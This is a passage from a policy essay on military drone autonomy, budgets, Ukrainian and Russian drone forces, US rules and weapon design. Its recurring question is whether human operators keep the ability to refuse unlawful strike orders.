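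Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. They develop these systems themselves, and "supported" needn't mean that each mission involved a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as a group of drones that share information and redivide the work after losses. This excludes large numbers of drones launched together on fixed routes, as in Russia's Shahed raids. By that definition, Ukraine has real but small swarms, and neither Ukraine nor Russia uses them on a large scale. The head of the guidance company The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated".

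### Does a shortage of operators force armies to automate the decision?

A shortage of operators doesn't by itself justify autonomous strikes. Even if each operator must control more drones, it doesn't follow that they can't decide every strike. A bomber pilot who spends 50 minutes flying and five minutes attacking would save 91 percent of that time by automating the flight and only 9 percent by automating the attack.

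Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering sells autonomy modules, told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that 70 to 80 percent of the current need is for reconnaissance. A small Mavic quadcopter with one of these modules flies to an observation point, works there for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera.

Still, once the bombers fly themselves, almost all of the pilot's remaining work is lining up strikes. A commander who then wants more bombers per pilot can no longer save much time on the journey and will look for savings in the five minutes spent lining up the strike. Automating the journey takes no judgment away from the pilot, but cutting into those five minutes may. This is a better version of the argument from shortage, and it applies most strongly to an army that has already automated everything else.

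Such an army could still have a person approve each target by making drones wait their turn. If ten reconnaissance drones each found a possible target every ten minutes, they would find an average of one a minute between them. Two people who need a minute per target could judge them all and be busy only half the time, which is eight fewer people than if each drone had its own pilot. If all ten found something at once, the operators would get to the last targets after four minutes, and a drone that can fly for half an hour could easily wait that long.

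A queue of targets awaiting an operator's judgment needs a working link, and some targets will be gone before the operator reaches them. A single-use FPV drone with a few minutes of battery left can't circle for long. A commander who doesn't want to wait could let the drones strike unless somebody stops them, but then they would also hit the targets that nobody had time to judge. The commander would be choosing this to save a few more operators or minutes, not because the shortage of operators required it.

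Training more operators is the most obvious alternative to autonomy. Yakulis thinks skilled pilots with simple drones will always beat poorly trained pilots with advanced ones. The case for more training is stronger in the United States than in Ukraine, because the United States has plenty of people and has barely started. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and Marine Corps courses last two to 15 days, so both services could train many more people if they found the instructors. Yakulis admits that every experienced sergeant who becomes an instructor leaves a combat unit with one fewer. Ukraine has less room to expand because its frontline units are already badly understrength, and each new pilot could otherwise have been holding a trench.

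A force can also reduce the training it needs by buying fewer kinds of drone. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the Pentagon's main group for autonomous weapons, visited a special forces unit in Alabama that was using six to eight systems, each requiring different skills. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), the soldiers asked him to pick one or two. Common controls would let pilots switch between drones without retraining, and nobody would lose the chance to refuse.

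Autonomy also raises the price of each drone. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-flying model that locks on to the target its pilot picks. At $2,500, the autonomous drone would have to destroy about three and a half times as many targets per drone launched to cost the same per target. Sine Engineering says that one autonomous drone can replace up to ten simple drones on difficult missions. The Fourth Law, which sells lock-on modules, would rather improve the cheap drones and says this makes them two to four times as effective. Each company recommends what it sells, but the pilot still picks the target with the cheaper drone.

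These prices don't include the cost of the pilot. An army short of people might pay an extra $1,800 per drone to free somebody for other work, so the extra cost is a weaker objection in Ukraine than in a country that could hire more pilots.

Automated fleets also need people. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. Steckler mentions that catapults for larger drones break after about 20 launches, and that it takes hours of engineering to make new software work on drones from many different makers. Ground robots need even more help. Those made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross only short stretches without a link to the operator, who then takes over again.

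So autonomy may change which jobs people do more than it reduces the number of people. This matters for refusal because a technician who repairs a catapult cannot decline a particular strike. If a unit replaced eight pilots with eight mechanics and programmers, it would have as many personnel as before, but eight fewer people who could refuse to attack a particular truck.

### The American request for $54.6 billion

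In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which buys and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. This was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The full request for drones and defences against them came to about $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, which also discusses plans for the new command.

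*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down the Pentagon's $54 billion total and shows that not all of it was for machines that need no operators.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

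Collaborative autonomy, the software that lets drones work together, would get about 8 percent, and nearly four times as much would go to buying uncrewed vehicles. If the vehicles arrived on time and the software didn't, the spending would worsen the shortage of operators.

Congress has so far offered much less. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee's bill included $1 billion for the group (*Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion (*Defense, 2027*). If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. Even the House's figure would be more than four times the previous year's budget. Both figures come from committee bills, and the final amount depends on what the two chambers agree on.

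The Senate Appropriations Committee supports buying drones but objects to funding long-term programmes with one-time money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The Pentagon may also not have expected to spend the $53.6 billion quickly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, the budget analyst Todd Harrison said it was meant to last five years, or about $11 billion a year.

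By September, reconciliation looked increasingly unlikely to pass. Marks said he worried most about getting nothing and losing momentum. In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, though Oliverio notes that this may not be the same money. As an alternative, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, talked in June about giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

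### Why money alone won't produce autonomous fleets

In a paper for Carnegie, Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Many would remain even if Congress provided all the money needed. Replicator, a Biden administration programme that DAWG absorbed, was meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades that cost about $100,000 each.

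Autonomous technology is weakest on the small, cheap drones that need the most pilots. Steckler reports that the best software for detecting objects performs about 30 percent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory. A large uncrewed jet can carry better sensors and computers. He therefore expects that the United States may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones. If he is right, both the shortage of pilots and their ability to refuse will last for years.

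One of his examples shows how giving an operator more vehicles can fail. From 2014 the U.S. Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, partly so that helicopter crews could use the drone's camera and even take control of the drone. But the crews were already fully occupied with flying and their own sensors. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could, and some units left theirs at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme going until 2025. Under the formula, a crew with no attention to spare can't handle an extra vehicle, however long that vehicle can fly alone.

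Soldiers may also distrust the software. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based update because he didn't know how it would behave in combat. Careful testing could build trust, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent.

Human oversight comes last on Steckler's list. Pilots told him they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. When permission takes an hour, finding the target faster or letting one pilot control five drones hardly speeds up the strike. Shortening the approval would save a commander far more time. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise oversight without removing it, while Hegseth has complained about "overbearing rules of engagement". Relaxing those rules would cost nothing,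 require no new technology and leave every pilot in place, but each pilot would have less time to object and fewer colleagues whose doubts might stop the strike.

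## Much firepower in the hands of few operators

Even if a person still approves every shot a drone fires, an unlawful order's chance of success depends on how many people have to carry it out and who picked them. A commander can handpick ten operators, but has to draw thousands from the army more or less as it is.

### When everyone must comply and when one person is enough

Let r be the probability that an operator refuses a particular order, and assume for now that operators decide independently. If m operators must all comply, the order succeeds with probability (1 − r)^m. If only one must comply and the commander can ask up to k operators in turn, the order fails only if all k refuse, so it succeeds with probability 1 − r^k.

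| The order needs | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 operators | 35% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| All of 100 operators | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Any one of 3 operators | 99.9% | 87.5% | 27% |
| Any one of 10 operators | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 65% |

If each operator independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, an order that needs all of a hundred operators will almost always be stopped. An order that any one of three operators can carry out is stopped only if all three refuse, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. Richard Rynearson's refusal to help kill an American citizen didn't stop the strike because someone else could take his place.

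Substitutes help much less when nearly everyone objects. If 90 percent of operators would refuse, the commander has to be ready to ask 22 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding one who agrees, and everyone he asks learns about the order.

The near-zero figure for a hundred operators also holds only if no one can replace those who refuse. If the president in the earlier example needs all hundred drones above his palace to fire, 20 reserve pilots raise his chance of success from almost zero to about 99 percent.

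He probably doesn't need all of them, so suppose 80 are enough. Either each drone has its own pilot, or ten operators control ten each. The second arrangement becomes easier as software lets one person handle more vehicles.

| Chance that an operator refuses | 100 operators with one drone each | 10 operators with ten drones each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 38% |

On average, the same share of the drones fires with ten operators as with a hundred pilots. But with a hundred pilots, an order that few object to almost always succeeds, and one that 30 percent object to almost always fails. With only ten operators, chance matters much more, and the order that 30 percent object to succeeds more than a third of the time. The president could raise that chance further by choosing the ten.

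### Refusal and obedience both spread

Operators in one unit hear the same briefing, trust the same officers and watch one another, so they don't decide independently. In the extreme case where a unit always acts as one and refuses 10 percent of the time, an order has a 90 percent chance of success whether it needs all hundred operators or any one of three. Compared with independent decisions, acting together makes an order that needs everyone far more likely to succeed and an order that needs only one willing person less likely to succeed.

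A milder version has the same effect. Suppose ten operators must all comply, and seeing the first one obey cuts everyone else's chance of refusing from 10 percent to 2. The order then succeeds 75 percent of the time instead of 35. Or suppose the commander needs only one of three operators, but the first refusal raises the second operator's chance of refusing from 10 percent to 50, and a second refusal raises the third's to 70. All three then refuse 3.5 percent of the time, 35 times as often as if they decided independently. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an open refusal can achieve more than a quiet excuse about a bad picture, which gives nobody else a reason to refuse.

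Stanley Milgram found in his obedience experiments that peers strongly affected whether people obeyed. In one version, two accomplices posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers went on to 450 volts. When an obedient partner pressed the switch for them, almost everyone continued. But Milgram's volunteers were strangers who could go home afterwards. Drone pilots have to keep working with the people they defy, which makes it harder to refuse first but may make a refusal more persuasive to their colleagues.

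### Ten people chosen from a thousand

A small group of operators is easier to control than a large one. Suppose 300 of an army's 1,000 drone operators would refuse to fire on a crowd. An order that requires 900 of them will fail whomever the commander chooses. If the order requires only ten, it has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding when he picks them at random, and a 60 percent chance when he vets them well enough to cut each operator's chance of refusing to 5 percent.

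He can also pay ten people well, house them away from other units, control what news and legal advice they get, and have someone watch every screen, which he couldn't do with a thousand. Some of the selection happens without anyone planning it, because people who dislike killing tend to leave drone crews or never join.

But a small group of specialists also has power over its commander. When ten people fly a hundred drones, each operator who refuses grounds ten drones, and a rifleman can't take over without months of training. Specialists know one another, so they can agree in advance on what they won't do.

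In July 2023 more than 1,100 Israeli air force reservists, including drone operators, threatened to stop volunteering for duty if parliament passed a law limiting the Supreme Court's powers. Parliament passed it days later. Although the reservists were not refusing to carry out an attack, the case shows that specialists can organise on a large scale, and that a government may go ahead despite the risk of losing their service.

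Which side has the advantage probably depends on time. Someone planning a coup can spend months choosing loyal crews, who then have minutes to discuss the order. In that situation, the choice of crews matters more than their scarcity. If the crews have to carry out the order for weeks, they get tired, hear what they have done and need replacements, and the commander may run out of people he can trust.

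### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukraine has a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, commanded by Robert Brovdi. In November 2025, the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production* (2025) reported that the branch made up 2 percent of the armed forces and caused 35 percent of the damage to Russian personnel and other targets. In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026) cited the branch's own data, according to which it had 2.5 percent of the personnel and caused roughly a third of Russian losses over the previous 12 months. Reuters could not verify Brovdi's figures.

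If the June figures are right, each member of the branch accounted for about 13 times as many Russian losses as the average member of Ukraine's armed forces. This ratio exaggerates the difference between a drone pilot and other fighters, because the average includes cooks, medics and clerks. Pilots also depend on the infantry holding trenches a few kilometres in front of them. Critics quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* say Brovdi's units have had more resources than others.

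It isn't always clear whether the branch's figures count only the dead or also the wounded. Reuters reports that the branch killed more than 50,900 Russian soldiers in the first five months of 2026. In an address on the day the Reuters article appeared, Brovdi claimed 102,000 killed or wounded over 12 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026). The two figures average about 10,200 and 8,500 a month, which would fit a single count that rose over time, so the Reuters figure probably includes the wounded too.

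The count has continued to rise. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) gives Brovdi's figures of 13,468 Russian soldiers hit in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November. Ukraine verified the strikes in its own Delta system, so the side that made the claim also checked it.

Many Ukrainian drone operators serve outside the Unmanned Systems Forces. Ukrainian drones of all kinds had caused 302,000 Russian casualties in 2026 by late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian military news agency. The Unmanned Systems Forces' published figures for seven of those ten months add up to about 81,000. If the missing months of June, July and August were similar, the branch caused just under 40 percent of the drone casualties, and operators elsewhere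 in the military caused the rest.

The branch is also too large for commanders to handpick its members for an unlawful order. At 2.5 percent of an armed force of 900,000, it would have 22,500 people, though many of them repair drones or plan missions instead of flying. Brovdi wants to double the branch's share to 5 percent. *Every second Russian will fall to drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that the branch opened 15,000 new posts in October 2025, half of them for civilian specialists. Such growth makes individual operators easier to replace within a few months, but it also makes commanders less choosy about whom they recruit.

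Some operators may be refusing by leaving. Livingstone reports that in January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister put the number of troops absent without leave at about 200,000. The president's office says he discussed the problem with drone commanders in November 2025, but it doesn't say how many drone operators had left or whether any objected to particular strikes.

Brovdi told Reuters that he hopes to use data analysis to take "the human factor" out of warfare, because people get tired, are biased and make mistakes. His headquarters archives 10 to 12 terabytes of information a day for future AI models. If most of the archived footage shows strikes that went ahead, software trained on it will learn much more about how operators attack than about why they sometimes don't.

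### Points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine also gives units points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each weapon or vehicle they destroy. Units exchange the points for equipment in an online government store. Brave1, the government agency behind the programme, which is called ePoints, usually requires at least two videos as proof, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

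Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 units had used points to order over 500,000 drones in less than a year. It values these orders at more than 33 billion hryvnias, or roughly three-quarters of a billion dollars. Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*, reports that frontline units had ordered over $2 billion of equipment from Brave1 Market by November 2026, though this later total may include orders that units paid for in other ways. About 95 percent of drone units have joined the points system, and the defence minister has presented a leaderboard of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

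The programme serves an obvious military purpose by sending equipment to units that use it well and letting them choose what they need. But it also makes refusing harder. A crew that doesn't fire at a man because something looks wrong gets no confirmed hit, and its unit may get fewer drones as a result. Those drones may protect the crew's friends, so a pilot who would never kill for money could still feel pressure to fire.

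Over time, the points could also move firepower towards the units that refuse least. If two equally skilled units bought all their drones with points from their previous round of hits, and one of them declined one target in ten, that unit would have 90 percent as many drones as the other after one round and 35 percent as many after ten. The real effect must be much smaller, because units also get drones through ordinary supply and differ far more in skill than in how often they refuse.

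The government can change what it rewards. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*, units also get points for rescues and reconnaissance, so a crew can earn points without killing anyone.

A reluctant crew can still go unnoticed because so many sorties miss. Brovdi's branch claims 360,000 targets hit in 1.7 million combat sorties, or about one for every five, so a pilot who occasionally spares somebody on purpose is hard to tell from an unlucky one. Closer measurement would make such refusals harder to hide. Brovdi says in NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* that crews average about three confirmed hits a month, and he proposes a standard of ten. A crew trying to reach ten would have less room to pass up doubtful targets.

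### Rubicon and Russia's drone branch

Russia's best-known drone organisation, the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, became prominent in 2025. Its teams work along the whole front, attacking supply routes, intercepting reconnaissance drones and hunting Ukrainian drone operators. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) describes it as an elite force whose quality has reportedly fallen as it has grown. The newspaper doesn't report what share of Ukrainian losses it causes, so Rubicon's concentration of firepower can't be compared with that of Brovdi's branch.

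Rubicon is part of a much larger expansion. Brovdi says the number of people in Russian drone units rose from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, and that Russia aims to reach 168,000 by the end of the year. He may have reason to exaggerate, as a commander fighting Russia who is asking for more people himself, but the target is close to the one Andy Yakulis gives.

In autumn 2025 Russia created a separate branch for uncrewed systems. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is almost certain that Russia did this to centralise command and oversight, absorb the many improvised units formed during the war, and standardise their tactics. It expects the branch to have about 190 battalions. Brovdi doubts that Russia can command such a force centrally.

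With 168,000 people, Russia's commanders can't choose everyone for loyalty, but they will have many other crews to try if one declines an order. Tighter central control could help them find another crew faster. It could also break up improvised units whose members trust one another enough to refuse together.

### The planned American command

The United States now plans to put its drone efforts under one headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use, will lead it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

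A temporary team called Project Agincourt has one year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. The team's leaders set this deadline in a memo of 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the services what career fields to create for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
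| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command needs legislation. The memo adds that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

The command's declared purpose is efficiency. According to the memo, it will bring the armed services and industry together to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as an answer to a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology. Neither Hegseth's announcement nor the published parts of the memo mention making operators more obedient, so any effect on refusal is an inference.

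The command could weaken or strengthen operators' ability to refuse. A single headquarters that knew every available crew could pass a rejected order to another crew within minutes, and by the arithmetic above, a few substitutes are enough to defeat most refusals. It could also choose which operators work on the most sensitive missions. But the planned career fields would create a profession with its own instructors and standards, whose members might support one another in refusing an unlawful order. Each service will also have its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), so operators may still answer partly to separate hierarchies.

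It matters a lot whether the command will order strikes itself or mainly buy drones and train people for other commanders. Its mission statement includes delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean either.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, a smaller organisation with almost the same name, has a clearer combat role. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (April 2026) announced it as a regional command for Latin America and the Caribbean that will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and other uncrewed systems, including against drug cartels. Some of the disputed boat strikes have taken place in that region, but the announcement doesn't say that the new command will carry out such strikes.

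Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Its reasoning would also apply to piloted drones if one headquarters could choose all their pilots.

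## Rules and designs that keep a person able to decline

A rule protects an operator's ability to refuse only if it prohibits the weapon from firing when the operator does nothing. Officials who promise human control of weapons usually mean that a person will be somewhere in the process, which does not guarantee this protection.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment hours before a strike, so the directive does not ensure that an operator can refuse to carry it out. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

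The Pentagon now describes the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive requires only appropriate human judgment. The official added that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, which means an operator can be blamed even for a strike they couldn't prevent.

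On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year, according to CSIS. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained sets deadlines for the new drone command but lists no step concerning the directive. The Pentagon could have revised it quietly, as it did with its joint targeting doctrine in April.

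Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and human judgment. But his six questions are about friendly fire, enemy tampering, harm to civilians and relations with allies. A weapon that never hit the wrong target would resolve most of these concerns, even if no one could refuse to use it.

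Yearly reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy can be outdated six months after officials write it. But the Pentagon can weaken its own directive at any review without a vote in Congress, so a law would be harder to undo.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved such a law on 10 June as part of its annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. These requirements protect an operator's ability to veto a strike, but not the ability to withhold one by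 doing nothing. A drone that fires after a 30-second countdown unless the operator presses a cancel button could meet all of them.

The bill would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls this essentially a ban, but NOTUS notes that the text doesn't specify what the judgment would look like. The much clearer nuclear provision prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so neither could happen without a human decision.

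Most of the Senate language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Bills from other Democrats focus on accountability. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a clear chain of command for each system, including software that only recommends targets. In the House, Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) proposes "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". These two bills would help a court decide whom to blame after a strike.

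Of the proposals, Tokuda's draft *Amendment to H.R. 8800* comes closest to protecting refusal. It would change the House defense bill so that troops could use a weapon only with "human approval of the decision to operate" it. But one approval in the morning might be enough for a drone that searches for targets all day, and the defense secretary could waive the requirement.

The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, a gap the House committee's bill addresses. Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to extend its policies to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says this includes software for finding targets and matching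 weapons to them. The Pentagon would still decide what those policies require of a person.

None of this is law yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate vote to move towards debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that could combine the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune had not yet released the text of a deal, so it was unclear which of the rules on autonomy would survive. If the package fails, the proposals would be left to the new House that takes over in January with a Democratic majority. Democrats wrote most of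 the stricter proposals.

### Ukraine's rule

Ukraine's reported rule may protect refusal better than the American ones. If it bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, as Tom's Hardware reports, a drone is allowed to attack a soldier only if an operator has picked him. But a ban that covers only people would still allow a drone to target a truck without an operator's decision and kill the driver.

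Jamming and the shortage of skilled pilots give Ukraine reasons to relax the ban, and officials have been discussing looser rules with defence companies.

Ukraine could start by lifting the ban only along stretches of the front where no civilians remain. This would limit civilian deaths by mistake, and an operator who thinks every enemy soldier there is a fair target would have little reason to refuse. But soldiers also surrender at the front, and Ruslan Anitin, the Russian who gestured for mercy near Bakhmut, survived because a person was watching him.

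### The UN talks and the US-China statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The group's May 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Control" sounds stronger than the Pentagon's "judgment", but governments could disagree about what is appropriate in each context. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a clearer rule.

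The United States and China have made vaguer promises. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026). A commander who switches on a swarm is involved in a military decision, so putting the agreement Bessent described in writing would still permit fully autonomous attacks.

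| Rule | What it requires | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Appropriate human judgment over force | The weapon may fire |
| Senate committee's bill, ordinary weapons | Supervision and a way to intervene | The weapon may fire |
| Senate committee's bill, nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch | No launch |
| Tokuda's amendment | Human approval to operate a weapon | Depends on how much one approval covers |
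| Ukraine's ban, as Tom's Hardware describes it | No fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people | No attack on people |
| Bessent's account of the US-China talks | Human involvement in military decisions | The weapon may fire |

### What designers can build in

Designers can also build weapons in ways that protect the operator's ability to refuse. Each of these measures has a drawback in combat, and some stop working when the enemy jams the operator's link to the weapon.

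| Measure | Cost in combat | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Firing only on approval | Some targets escape while the drone waits | No new approvals arrive, so new attacks stop |
| Holding fire when the link drops | A jammer protects everything near it | Works, but wastes the drone |
| Approvals that expire | Attacks from far away may fail | Works, using a clock on the drone |
| A limit on approvals per minute | Fewer strikes when many targets appear | Makes no difference once approvals stop arriving |
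| A second approver | More staff and some delay | Works until the drone's own link fails |
| Raw video beside the software's labels | More data to send and more to look at | Often fails early |
| Records of refusals | Almost nothing | Works, because the ground station keeps them |

Operators are best able to refuse when a drone fires only with their approval and holds fire if the link drops, but an enemy can then easily defend itself by jamming the link. Drones that had to turn away whenever they lost contact would also lose much of the accuracy that onboard guidance gives them. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem, but only at short range.

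Expiring approvals are a reasonable compromise. If approvals expired after 15 seconds, a pilot who marked a truck from 400 metres, about 14 seconds' flight away, could still hit it after losing the link. A pilot who marked it from 2,000 metres would have to keep the link working for most of the flight, or the drone would break off. A fixed limit would also stop commanders from giving a drone a long time to finish its attack, which the directive allows.

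Limiting how fast operators can approve targets matters most when software finds targets faster than people can judge them. If judging a target properly takes 12 seconds, the console could be set to accept no more than five approvals a minute from each operator. Operators might still click without thinking, but they would gain no speed by doing so. The limit should not apply to a ship defending itself against missiles, because the delay could get the crew killed.

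Requiring a second approver may add little protection if the commander can replace anyone who refuses. Suppose each person has a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and the commander can try three candidates for each position. The commander would fill one position with someone willing 87.5 percent of the time, and would fill two about 77 percent of the time. The second approver helps much more if each person has a 90 percent chance of refusing, because it cuts the commander's chance of filling every position from 27 percent to 7 percent. It would also help if the second approver belonged to another command, so that the same officer couldn't choose both.

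Raw video needs a good data link. If jamming leaves only 20 kilobits a second, a 20-kilobyte photograph takes eight seconds to arrive and useful live video is impossible. The operator would then be approving a target from a labelled snapshot. Designers could disable the approval button whenever the video stops, but more targets would be lost.

Recording refusals would have almost no effect on combat but could hurt the operators who refuse. The Senate bill's records would show how a weapon selected its targets, not why an operator refused. A count of refusals could reveal a bad batch of targets or an order that many crews thought was wrong, but commanders could also use it to find and remove reluctant operators. One solution is to give commanders only totals and send the names to an inspector outside the chain of command. Even then, some pilots would lose the protection of refusing quietly.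 Two of the crew members Campo interviewed had avoided killing by rearranging the flying schedule, which is harder when somebody logs every refusal.

All these protections depend on who can change the software. If an officer can switch a hundred drones to automatic firing by radio, the president needs only that officer's cooperation. Requiring a cable to be plugged into each drone means he also needs mechanics, who may question the order. Designers could also require codes from two separate commands, or leave out the software for choosing targets altogether. These safeguards would slow updates, a serious drawback when drones need new software every six to 12 weeks. The military could still update navigation by radio and require the cable only for changes to firing rules.

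### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders. Unlike a remote operator, software on the drone wouldn't need a communications link, so it could still refuse during jamming. But it would have to judge whether an order was legal using the drone's small computer and whatever information its commanders had given it.

Somebody also has to define "lawful". The Justice Department had written a memo defending the order that Richard Rynearson refused, so software using a definition from the government's lawyers would have accepted that order. Courts are more independent, but a ruling can take months or years. If developers define it, a company's staff would settle disputed questions of war for an elected government.

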